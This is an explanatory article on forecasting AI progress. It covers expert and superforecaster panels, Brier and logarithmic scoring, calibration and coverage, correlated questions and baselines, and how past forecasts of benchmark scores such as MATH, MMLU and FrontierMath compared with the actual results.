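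The forecast also depends on which tasks are included. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AIs would have 50% time horizons of years to decades, and 90% time horizons of hours or days, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. These forecasts don't contradict Cotra's figure of over 100 hours, which was for METR's less precisely specified tasks.

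### How one superforecaster approached the Millennium question

The Millennium Prize Problems have no comparable trend, so forecasters have to rely more on judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* is an interview with Dan Mayland, who also worked on the LEAP paper.

Mayland began by interpreting "solved" to mean that the Clay Mathematics Institute had applied its rules, including the two-year wait. A solution would have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027, so he gave the 2027 date only a 2% chance. He noted that the institute's decision on the Poincaré conjecture, the one problem already solved, came seven years after publication.

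Next he looked for a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the institute named them, which implies about an 18% chance of another solution within five years. But Mayland rejected that rate because the problems are much older than the prize, about 100 years on average. By that count, mathematicians have solved one problem in roughly 700 years of combined attention to the seven. The six open problems would get another 30 years of combined attention over the next five years, which gives about a 4% chance. Both figures cover solutions by anyone, with or without AI.

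The biggest influence on Mayland's forecast was Demis Hassabis's statement in early 2025 that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide how far to trust this, since Hassabis, as the company's chief executive, had an interest in sounding optimistic. He was also unsure how much he could infer from benchmark scores, because these problems need deep thought over very long periods. He also considered Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people can be easy for machines, and vice versa.

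Finally, he did a pre-mortem, in which a forecaster imagines having been wrong and asks why. He might have overestimated how hard the problems are for AI, or believed too much of the hype. He thought he was more likely to have overestimated the difficulty, because AI tools were already in use and would not get worse. His forecasts were 40% for the end of 2030 and 80% for 2040.

The 40% forecast is bolder than it looks because, under his reading of the rules, a solution would have to be in print by the end of 2028 to count in 2030. The median expert and the median superforecaster on the panel both gave about 20% for 2030. Mayland suggested that some panelists had not seen Hassabis's statement, or had given more weight to the institute's rules.

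### How LEAP collects forecasts

LEAP's main purpose is to ask the same people repeatedly, so that changes in the results reflect changes of mind rather than different respondents. Its 339 experts are computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. Murphy and colleagues selected them through citations, conference papers, work on leading models and jobs at prominent institutions, and let invited experts recommend others. The panel also has about 60 superforecasters and a large sample of the US public. LEAP's (2025) report on the survey with the Millennium question includes answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

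Only 57 of the 1,640 people on the list of industry professionals (about 3.5%) completed a survey, as did 96 of the 881 policy researchers (11%). Murphy and colleagues therefore weighted the answers to match the groups they had aimed to survey. Weighting can correct for visible differences, such as type of job, but not for people declining to answer because they think the exercise is pointless.

Panellists get new questions every month, and the organisers plan to continue for at least three years. From the second year they will also repeat old questions. Some questions resolve within months and others in 2040, so the organisers can test whether people who do well on the early ones differ from other panellists on the later ones. Superforecasters spent a median of 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with 44 for experts and 29 for the public.

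Each question comes with background information, which can affect the answers. For the share of work hours that AI assists, LEAP gave panellists a starting value of 2%, from an early version of a paper. A later version corrected this to about 4.1%. The experts' median forecast for 2030 was 18%, which is nine times the value they had seen but only a little over four times the corrected one. A forecaster who multiplied the starting value to reach an answer might have answered twice as high if given the corrected figure.

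### What a median hides

LEAP usually reports the median of its panellists' forecasts. A few careless or extreme answers hardly move a median, and Murphy and colleagues cite research in which this simple method did well on many kinds of question.

The median works less well when a panel is split. On the Millennium question for 2040, the experts' median was 60%, but a quarter of them gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. In an extreme hypothetical case, if six people say 10% and five say 90%, the median is 10%. If one of the six switches to 90%, the median jumps to 90%, although the other ten forecasts are unchanged. The average would rise only from 46% to 54%.

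For unlikely events, the median forecast can hide a minority who give much higher probabilities. If three people say 1%, one says 20% and another says 40%, the median is 1% and the average is nearly 13%. The average is not always better, since the two high forecasts may be mistakes, but readers need to know that those forecasts exist.

A median can also be too cautious when forecasters know different things. Suppose everyone starts at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Two forecasters each find a separate piece of evidence that doubles the odds, so each says 33%, which is also their median. But someone who knew both facts would double the odds twice, reaching 4 to 4, or 50%. Mayland's guess that others had missed Hassabis's statement may be an example. The opposite problem arises when everyone relies on the same benchmark or trend. Then the forecasts agree because they share a source, and adding more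 forecasters does little to correct an error in it.

LEAP collects panellists' written reasons, which help to tell these cases apart and can also show that people understood a question differently. Murphy and colleagues dropped one question, about AI use in schools, because so many panellists had misread it.

### Revising a forecast

A good revision to a forecast states what changed and by how much. In Redwood Research's post about large software tasks, the author nearly doubled the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, from around 15% to just under 30%. The odds rose by a factor of a little over two, so the author treated the new evidence as about twice as likely in a world where automation arrives by then as in one where it doesn't. The author also warned that these guesses were unstable, so a change of a few percentage points means little.

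Forecasts sometimes move because the measurement changed. In the first half of 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, updated its forecast of when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the group switched to METR's new version of the time horizon, which gave faster doubling times, and partly because of data from newly tested models. Data from a new model is fresh evidence of progress, but a change of measure mostly corrects an earlier reading, so a forecaster who has already allowed for the faster trend should not count the change again.

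### AI systems as forecasters of AI

AI systems can now produce forecasts cheaply and update them as often as anyone likes, which would make them useful for tracking AI progress if they could predict it well. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considered them at least as good as top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but not on questions about AI progress. Alexander wrote that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

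One such miss is weak evidence, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. A series of misses in the same direction is stronger evidence, but weaker than it seems, because a single wrong assumption about the pace of progress can make many forecasts wrong at once. Some of the experts Alexander consulted doubted that there was a problem. But if AI and human forecasters do make the same mistake, averaging their forecasts will not remove it.

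AI systems may also have trouble with conditional questions, such as how fast models would improve if companies had half as much computing power. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this around late 2025 and found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI had improved since then but was still behind the best superforecasters.

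Conditional forecasts are hard to check because only one of the possible futures happens. The institute is therefore testing AI systems on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on from there many times. They can then compare a system's forecast of the change's effect with what happens in the game. Poor forecasts would be a reason to distrust the system's answers about what would speed up or slow down AI progress, though good ones would not show that it can predict that progress.

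## How forecasts are scored and what calibration means

Events with a 30% chance happen fairly often, so a 30% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happens. People judge a forecaster by comparing the stated probabilities with what happened across many forecasts.

### Calibration and sharpness

*Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues) calls a forecasting method calibrated if events it gives a probability p happen with frequency p. For example, about 30% of the events it puts at 30% happen. A method is sharp if its ranges are narrower than those of a naive forecast, such as one based only on long-run averages. On yes-or-no questions, sharp forecasts are close to 0% or 100%.

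A forecaster can be well calibrated but not sharp, or the reverse. Suppose half the questions in a tournament turn out "yes". Someone who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which questions are more likely to turn out "yes". Someone who always answers 95% or 5%, and picks the right side only 70% of the time, is sharp but badly calibrated. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

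Judging by calibration alone can favour the less useful forecaster. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of 100 cardinals electing one of themselves pope, with forecasters estimating each cardinal's chances. A forecaster who gives everyone 1% is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of the 100 becomes pope. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners and about 0.5% to each of the others. If a front-runner wins, one in five of the 10% forecasts comes true, which looks like poor calibration even though this forecaster gave the winner ten times the probability that the first one did.

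### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Scoring rules combine calibration and sharpness in one number. The two best-known ones date from 1950 and 1952, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review of the subject. If p is the stated probability, and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then

Brier score = (p − y)²

logarithmic score = y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

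A lower Brier score is better, with 0 the best and 1 the worst. Logarithmic scores are negative, and those closer to 0 are better. Here is how two forecasts of the same event compare:

| Forecast | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if it doesn't | Logarithmic, if it happens | Logarithmic, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | −1.61 | −0.22 |
| 7% | 0.86 | 0.005 | −2.66 | −0.07 |

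The Brier score hardly distinguishes between very low forecasts. If an event happens, a 1% forecast scores 0.980 and a 0.1% forecast scores 0.998. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9, and a forecast of 0% scores minus infinity. The logarithmic score is therefore better at comparing forecasters after an event that nearly everyone thought unlikely, but one reckless answer, or one mistake by the organisers, can ruin a good record. A forecaster who is certain that something won't happen, but thinks the organisers settle 2% of questions wrongly, should answer 2%.

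Both rules are strictly proper, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they really believe. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the true probability is q and the forecaster reports p, then

expected Brier score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the penalty for misjudging the probability, and it is zero only when p equals q. The share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, which some studies report as "accuracy", isn't strictly proper, because forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same score.

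In the tournament where half the answers are "yes", the person who always says 50%, which takes no knowledge, has a Brier score of 0.25. The one who says 95% or 5% does worse, averaging 0.27, but would have averaged 0.21 by saying 70% or 30% instead. The better-informed forecaster of the papal election also has the better Brier score, 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

The second term, q(1 − q), comes from the event's unpredictability, and better probability estimates can't remove it. It is 0.25 for a coin toss but only 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance, so Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable. Paleka and colleagues describe a test with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about rare events. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin tosses averages about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but lowers the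 average score on the coin-toss questions from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10 overall and ranks higher. Many of the AI events that people most want to foresee seem unlikely beforehand, so predicting them correctly improves an average Brier score only slightly.

### How often a range contains the answer

When the answer is a quantity, such as a test score, forecasters often give a range that they think has an 80% or 90% chance of containing it. The basic check is

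coverage = ranges that contain the true value / all ranges

A calibrated forecaster's 80% ranges have a coverage of about 80% over many questions.

Sometimes the ranges are clearly too narrow before anyone knows the answer. In November 2024, Carlini asked readers of *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) roughly 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. Readers answered half with a probability and half with a 90% range. For one question, they estimated what share of the participants in a programming contest the best AI system would have beaten. Their ranges were so narrow, and overlapped so little, that no possible answer fell inside more than half of them. At least half of the readers were therefore certain to be wrong, although each claimed a 90% chance of being right. A range of 0% to 100% would have been certain to contain the answer.

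Carlini (2025) found the same overconfidence throughout the survey, whether people expected a lot from AI or very little. Some respondents were 90% sure that the most valuable AI company would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. Another gave a range from $2 billion to $20 trillion. On the programming question, some people's highest guess was below the middle of the field, a level Carlini thought a model had probably already passed when they answered. The latest published results are from February 2025, when it was too early for Carlini to grade any answers. Carlini had promised to email participants every January from 2026 to 2030 about how their predictions were holding up.

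Respondents to another survey did much better. AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025, and let them add 80% ranges. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports coverage for seven questions, from 57.7% for the combined revenue of three AI companies to 87.0% for the best score on SWE-bench Verified, with an average of about 77%. The two groups aren't strictly comparable. AI Digest's respondents were forecasting only a year ahead, and fewer than half gave a range, so those who did may have been the more practised forecasters.

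Good coverage doesn't prove skill either. A forecaster can get exactly 80% coverage by giving absurdly wide ranges on eight questions and ranges that are sure to miss on the other two. The usual remedy is to score each range by its width plus a penalty if it misses, so lower scores are better. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance from the range to the true value. The best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was about 40%, so a range of 30% to 50% would score 20, 0% to 100% would score 100, and 25% to 35% would score 10 + 10 × 5 = 60.

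### What one surprise can show

One surprise, such as the Millennium Prize solution to which leading forecasters had given a 5% chance, can change which of two forecasters to trust, though it can't show that either is badly calibrated. Suppose one forecaster gave an event a 20% chance and another gave it 7%. If it happens, the first had given it 20/7, or 2.9, times the probability that the second did. The difference between their logarithmic scores, −1.61 − (−2.66) = 1.05, is the natural logarithm of that ratio. Someone who had trusted them equally should now put about 74% of that trust in the first forecaster. If the event hadn't happened, the ratio would have favored the second forecaster, but only by 0.93/0.80, or 1.16. For independent events these ratios multiply because, as *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains, the sum of a forecaster's logarithmic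 scores is the logarithm of the probability they gave to everything that happened. It would therefore take about seven such non-events to cancel one surprise.

The comparison is fair only if it also counts the times when nothing happened. The public tends to look back at forecasts after a disaster or a breakthrough, and *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this can make bad forecasters look good. In a simulation of 10,000 outcomes, one set of forecasts used all the available information, and another added 2.5 to each of those forecasts. Over all outcomes, the average squared error was 0.67 for the original forecasts and 6.96 for the inflated ones. Among the largest 5% of outcomes, the inflated forecasts had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12. In the same way, a person who predicts an AI breakthrough every month will look accurate to anyone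 who checks only the months when one happens.

A run of surprises is stronger evidence of bad calibration. Suppose a forecaster gives honest 80% ranges for ten independent questions. The expected number of misses is two, and the probability of five or more is

Σ (k = 5 to 10) C(10, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.033

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k questions are the misses. A calibrated forecaster would do this badly only about 3% of the time, so five misses would be a good reason to doubt the ranges, if the questions really were independent.

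### Why ten misses may count as one or two

Forecasting questions about AI are usually not independent. OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, caused the sudden jump on FrontierMath and also raised the best SWE-bench Verified score from 55% to almost 72%. Anyone who had failed to foresee o3 had forecast too low on both benchmarks. The best score on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research tasks, hardly changed. Epoch AI suggested that the benchmarks in the AI Digest survey rise together because they reflect the same underlying ability.

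Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone discovers a better training method this year. If that happens, each of a forecaster's ten ranges has an 80% chance of missing. Otherwise, each has a 5% chance. The overall chance of a miss is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 20%, so the forecaster's 80% ranges are well calibrated. But the chance of five or more misses is about 20%, rather than the 3% it would be if the misses were independent, because that many misses is almost certain if the method is discovered and very unlikely otherwise.

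A standard formula converts correlated results into an equivalent number of independent ones. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives it for repeated attempts by a language model, but it holds for any n yes-or-no results in which every pair has the same correlation ρ:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the example, the correlation ρ between any two misses is about 0.56, so ten questions provide as much evidence as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.56), or about 1.7, independent ones. Adding questions hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.8 here. Ten misses in a year when one new method affected all the answers should therefore count as one or two. The same applies to ten successes by someone who happened to expect the method.

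Researchers often leave correlation between questions out of their calculations. The statistical tests in *ForecastBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark, treat the questions as independent. The paper acknowledges that this could lead to too much confidence that one model forecasts better than another, but suggests that the variety of topics limits the problem. A set of questions only about AI lacks that variety.

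Correlated questions also make gambling more likely to win a contest. If all ten questions depend on the same event, which has a 50% chance of happening, an honest forecaster answers 50% to each and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who answers 100% to each has an equal chance of getting a perfect 0 or the worst possible score, 1. The gambler's average score is 0.5, twice as bad as the honest forecaster's, but the gambler still wins half the time. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with new forecasts at the start of each, so that one lucky bet can't decide the ranking. A person who came first in a single year of fast AI progress may have been perceptive, or may just have bet everything on fast progress.

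### Simple baselines

A forecasting score means little unless readers know how hard the questions were. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that most past long-range forecasting exercises could not be compared with a simple method, so it was hard to tell whether a good record reflected skill or easy questions.

Two baselines need almost no judgement. The no-change baseline predicts that a quantity will stay where it is and that unusual events won't happen. The continued-trend baseline extends the recent rate of change. Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 40%, up from 20% a year ago. For next year, the no-change baseline predicts 40% and the continued-trend baseline predicts 60%. If the result is 65%, a forecaster who said 55% was off by 10 points, which is much better than the no-change baseline's 25 points but worse than the continued-trend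 baseline's 5.

The no-change baseline is easy to beat on AI benchmarks because the best score to date can rise but never fall, so the baseline is always either exactly right or too low. The continued trend is harder to beat, though someone has to choose its scale and starting date before the result is known. In other subjects, both baselines can be surprisingly hard to beat. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, individual forecasters beat neither baseline in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), partly because many of its questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities.

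To express the comparison as one number, forecasters can use

skill = 1 − (forecaster's average score / baseline's average score)

for any score where lower is better. A skill of 0 means that the forecaster did no better than the baseline, and a negative value means worse.

### Scoring a forecast before its deadline

Many forecasts about AI have deadlines in 2030 or 2040, and people want to know sooner who is doing well. Scoring only the questions that have already been settled gives a distorted picture, because a question such as "Will AI do X by 2030?" can turn out "yes" on any day before the deadline, but "no" only at the end of 2030.

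Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 40% chance of happening within four years, spread evenly over that time. After one year, about ten have happened and 90 are undecided. If someone scores only the settled questions, all of those 40% predictions came true, and the forecaster seems to have badly underestimated progress. A fair score compares the results with the 10% chance that the forecast implied for each event in the first year, and about 10% of the events did happen. Scorers can make this comparison when forecasters give probabilities for several dates or a full distribution over dates.

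Early settlement can also change what people predict. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, point out that a forecaster who prefers rewards now to rewards later should exaggerate the chance of anything that can come true early. Let q be the honest probability, e the part of it that would come early, and 1 + r the value of an early reward relative to a late one. The report with the best expected Brier score is then

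(q + er) / (1 + er)

With q at 30%, e at 20% and r at 0.5, the forecaster should say 36%.

Data from Metaculus fit this prediction. Hoga and Lehmann compared 775 questions that had a fixed date, such as elections, with 798 that could turn out "yes" at any time before a deadline. When forecasters said 25%, the event happened 23.2% of the time on the first kind of question and 17.1% on the second. The gap remained after they adjusted for topic and compared each forecaster's answers only with that person's other answers. They could not fully rule out a mental bias that affects the second kind of question for some other reason. Only 2–3% of the predictions concerned AI. Alexander thinks forecasts about AI have been too low every year, so any exaggeration of this kind may have hidden part of the error. As a remedy, Hoga and Lehmann prefer asking whether something will have happened by a fixed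 date and giving no reward until then.

Forecasts can also be scored on pace. If a score was predicted to rise by 20 points in a year and rises by 13, progress is at 65% of the predicted pace. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found roughly the same percentage for AI 2027's numerical predictions as a whole.

Organisers can also use reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for correctly predicting what a separate group of skilled forecasters will say. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which this made people nearly as accurate as scoring them against the real answers did, and the small difference could have been due to chance. But if skilled forecasters all underestimate how fast AI will progress, reciprocal scoring rewards everyone for agreeing with them.

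Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how uncertain an early grade can be. In each of five areas, such as games and mathematics, Cotra named an easier task that AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) graded the forecasts in mid-August with the help of two AI models. AI had done, or probably done, three of the easier tasks and arguably one of the harder ones. If AI did none of the remaining tasks by the end of the year, the average Brier score would be 0.22. If it did one more of the easier tasks, the score would be 0.16, which is what a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect from these probabilities.

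Some grades were also hard to settle. One model rated it likely that an AI agent had already organised a children's party without anyone documenting it, while the other rated it unlikely. At first, a model counted making a coherent four-minute film as done, but the best examples it found were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around.

### How the choice of questions biases a record

A forecaster's record depends on which questions it covers. Cotra chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and noted that such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. Finding that AI did them sooner than expected is therefore weak evidence that it will also do hard-to-specify work sooner than expected.

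General forecasting benchmarks have a different bias. Of 6,402 ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues list by subject, 3,353 were about security and defence, and nearly all of those came from a single database of armed conflicts. A model could do very well on these questions without knowing anything about the pace of AI research.

Writing questions after the event is riskier still. Researchers do this to test AI forecasters quickly, asking a model about events that took place after its training ended. But news reports mostly cover things that happened, so questions based on them are too often about surprises. Someone who wrote a test from the headlines of 2026 would ask whether AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, but probably not about the thousands of problems on which it failed. Almost any sensible forecaster from 2025 would look far too cautious on that test.

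A model can sometimes infer the answer to an old question if the tester keeps only questions with known answers. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a model that knows it is being graded in 2025 can work out that the answer must be "no". They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of grading.

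Forecasters can bias their records by answering only the questions they find easy. The safest way to compare two forecasters is therefore to use questions that both answered, from a list fixed before the outcomes were known.

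## How forecasts of test scores fared

In four forecasting exercises, people have predicted how well AI would do on particular tests, and many of the results are now known. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley whose research group had released MATH, put questions to professional forecasters on the website Hypermind. The XPT brought together 169 experts and superforecasters in 2022. AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, and the LEAP panel has been making forecasts since summer 2025. Most of the forecasts were too low, the worst by a factor of four, but a few were almost exactly right.

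| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Hypermind, 2021 | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind, 2021 | Actions in videos, June 2022 | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Hypermind, 2021 | Altered images, June 2022 | 70.4% | somewhat lower |
| XPT superforecasters / experts, 2022 | MATH score reached | 9.3% / 21.4% chance | happened |
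| XPT superforecasters / experts, 2022 | MMLU score reached | 7.2% / 25% chance | happened |
| XPT superforecasters / experts, 2022 | QuALITY score reached | 20.1% / 43.5% chance | happened |
| XPT superforecasters / experts, 2022 | Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% / 8.6% chance | happened |
| AI Digest respondents | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| AI Digest respondents | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
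| AI Digest respondents | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest respondents | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest respondents | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | 40.7% |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | 94% by September 2026, on corrected problems |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | 14% | at least 33% |
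| LEAP experts, 2026 | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |

The XPT figures are the chances that forecasters gave to what happened. The others are medians or point estimates of the score itself.

### MATH and MMLU from 2021 to 2023

Steinhardt offered $5,000 in prizes for each of four tests and asked forecasters to predict the best score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They expected the record on MATH to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022 and to pass 50% by 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 figure surprisingly high. But on 30 June 2022, Google researchers reported that their model Minerva had scored 50.3%, roughly the level forecast for three years later.

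If Google had published a day later, the record on 30 June would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high. When progress comes in jumps, a grade based on a single date depends partly on luck. Still, the forecasters had given almost no chance to a score anywhere near 50%, even though scores on LAMBADA, an older language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication.

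The forecasters also underestimated how well models would do on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. Their forecasts for the two vision tests were more accurate. Models recognised actions in videos somewhat more accurately than expected, and did somewhat worse than expected on images subtly altered to fool them. Both results were within the range the forecasters had considered possible.

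Hypermind's website limited how wide a range people could enter, which might have explained the misses. But one contestant, Eli Lifland, thought it 90% likely that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even without that limit. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, whose members had no such limit. Minerva's score of 50.3% in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

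Steinhardt then registered personal forecasts for June 2023, which did much better. The MATH record of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's range and the MMLU record of 86.4% at the 66th, both fairly close to the middle. The combined forecast on Metaculus did slightly better. Two results are too few to establish good calibration, but Steinhardt had also published the reasoning, which others could check. For MATH, Steinhardt had estimated the gains from specific improvements, such as better step-by-step prompting, and could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points. The record rose by 19 points. Steinhardt later attributed roughly 11 of them to a larger, better-trained model with more data, and 8 to training the model on solutions written out in clear steps. The original list included most of these improvements but not the extra data.

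The Hypermind forecasters' predictions for MMLU were again far too low. In July 2022 their median for the following June was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2%. GPT-4 set the record of 86.4%. One contestant had declined to answer the question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Some outsiders' errors therefore came from lacking information that people inside or close to a company already had.

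### The 2022 tournament

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the XPT ran from June to October 2022, so Minerva appeared while participants were still forecasting. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was only 55%. They raised their forecasts after hearing about Minerva, but the new forecasts were still too low.

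The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares how superforecasters and experts predicted AI scores on MATH, MMLU and the reading test QuALITY, and the date of the first AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The olympiad result surprised both groups most.

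Experts gave the olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters did. The product of these ratios across all four questions is about 65 in the experts' favour. That overstates the evidence, because a single mistaken view of language models could have caused all four errors. If the four results count as only one independent result, the factor is closer to 2.8, the geometric mean of the four ratios. This is modest evidence that the experts were better at forecasting AI.

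Both groups expected too much progress on clean energy, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

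Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions with known outcomes. Individuals did not beat either of two simple baselines, one assuming no change and the other a continued trend. Taking the group's median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change baseline, but it did not beat the trend baseline. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring about as well as a tournament participant at the 3rd percentile.

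These averages are a poor measure of accuracy on AI alone, because the questions also covered energy, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risks, so the results don't show whose views on those risks to trust.

### One-year forecasts for 2025

AI Digest recruited respondents mostly through X and its newsletter, and they were unusually interested in AI. Epoch AI reported that 73% had some professional or academic experience in the field, though most of them had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

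Their median forecasts were very close on two of the five benchmarks. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning tasks, scored so that the code a model starts with gets 0 and a solution by human experts gets 1. The best score at the time of the survey was about 0.6. The median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13, though that result is for Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and another model might have done better. Some people predicted scores above the estimated maximum of 1.82.

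The FrontierMath median was even closer, but partly by luck. Some respondents answered before OpenAI announced o3, and others answered after the announcement had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The first group's median was roughly 30% below the eventual result and the second group's was roughly 10% above it, so the errors partly cancelled out when AI Digest combined the groups.

People who answered after the announcement also had a misleading starting point. The 24% came from OpenAI's own test, but Epoch AI's figures decided the result, and the highest score it measured for o3 was 18.7%. Epoch AI's review reports that its writer had expected a score well above 50%. A forecast of 75% had seemed reasonable because about three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. Those levels described difficulty for people, though, and the order of difficulty was different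 for models. Models could also guess some answers from an informal argument.

Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. They argued that companies trained models specifically for the benchmark, that reasoning models were well suited to it, and that scores usually rise quickly once they are above the bottom of the scale. Epoch AI thought these arguments were right and was puzzled that scores were not closer to 90%. It doubted that faulty tasks were the reason, because it estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were faulty and different models had together solved 87% of them all. But OpenAI's audit implied a maximum score of about 84% for a model without inside knowledge of the tasks, which makes faulty tasks a more plausible explanation. Models could have solved some of the faulty tasks from memory, which could explain why the combined figure was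 higher than 84%.

On Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, respondents' forecasts were 20 points too low. Epoch AI read the reasons a few dozen respondents gave and found two common mistakes. Some thought the tasks were hard and did not extend the trend. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a high score might suggest that a model could carry out dangerous attacks.

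OSWorld tests whether a model can use a computer for simple jobs, such as adding page numbers to a document. Forecasters who predicted low scores thought models would struggle to interpret images of the screen, but a model can do many of the tasks without looking at the screen. The result is hard to interpret because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and a tenth of the tasks rely on live data from the internet.

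People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to give higher forecasts, but they were not more accurate. Those with later dates scored slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The two groups' similar accuracy is a reason not to conclude that human-level machines are on track for 2030, the respondents' median, just because the forecasts of benchmark scores were about right. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* called that conclusion a naive reading. A person can predict next year's test scores well and still be wrong about what those scores mean for the longer term. The same respondents expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

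AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026 and stopped taking answers on 25 January. The questions again cover benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion, and also how much AI speeds up people's work. Most can't be settled until the year ends, but separate 2026 forecasts by Cotra, who finished third in the 2025 survey, give an early indication. In August, Planned Obsolescence judged that AI was reaching the milestones in those forecasts 30% to 50% faster than Cotra had expected. For example, AI has solved the hardest problem at the 2026 olympiad, which Cotra had given an 80% chance of happening.

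### The LEAP panel's forecasts so far

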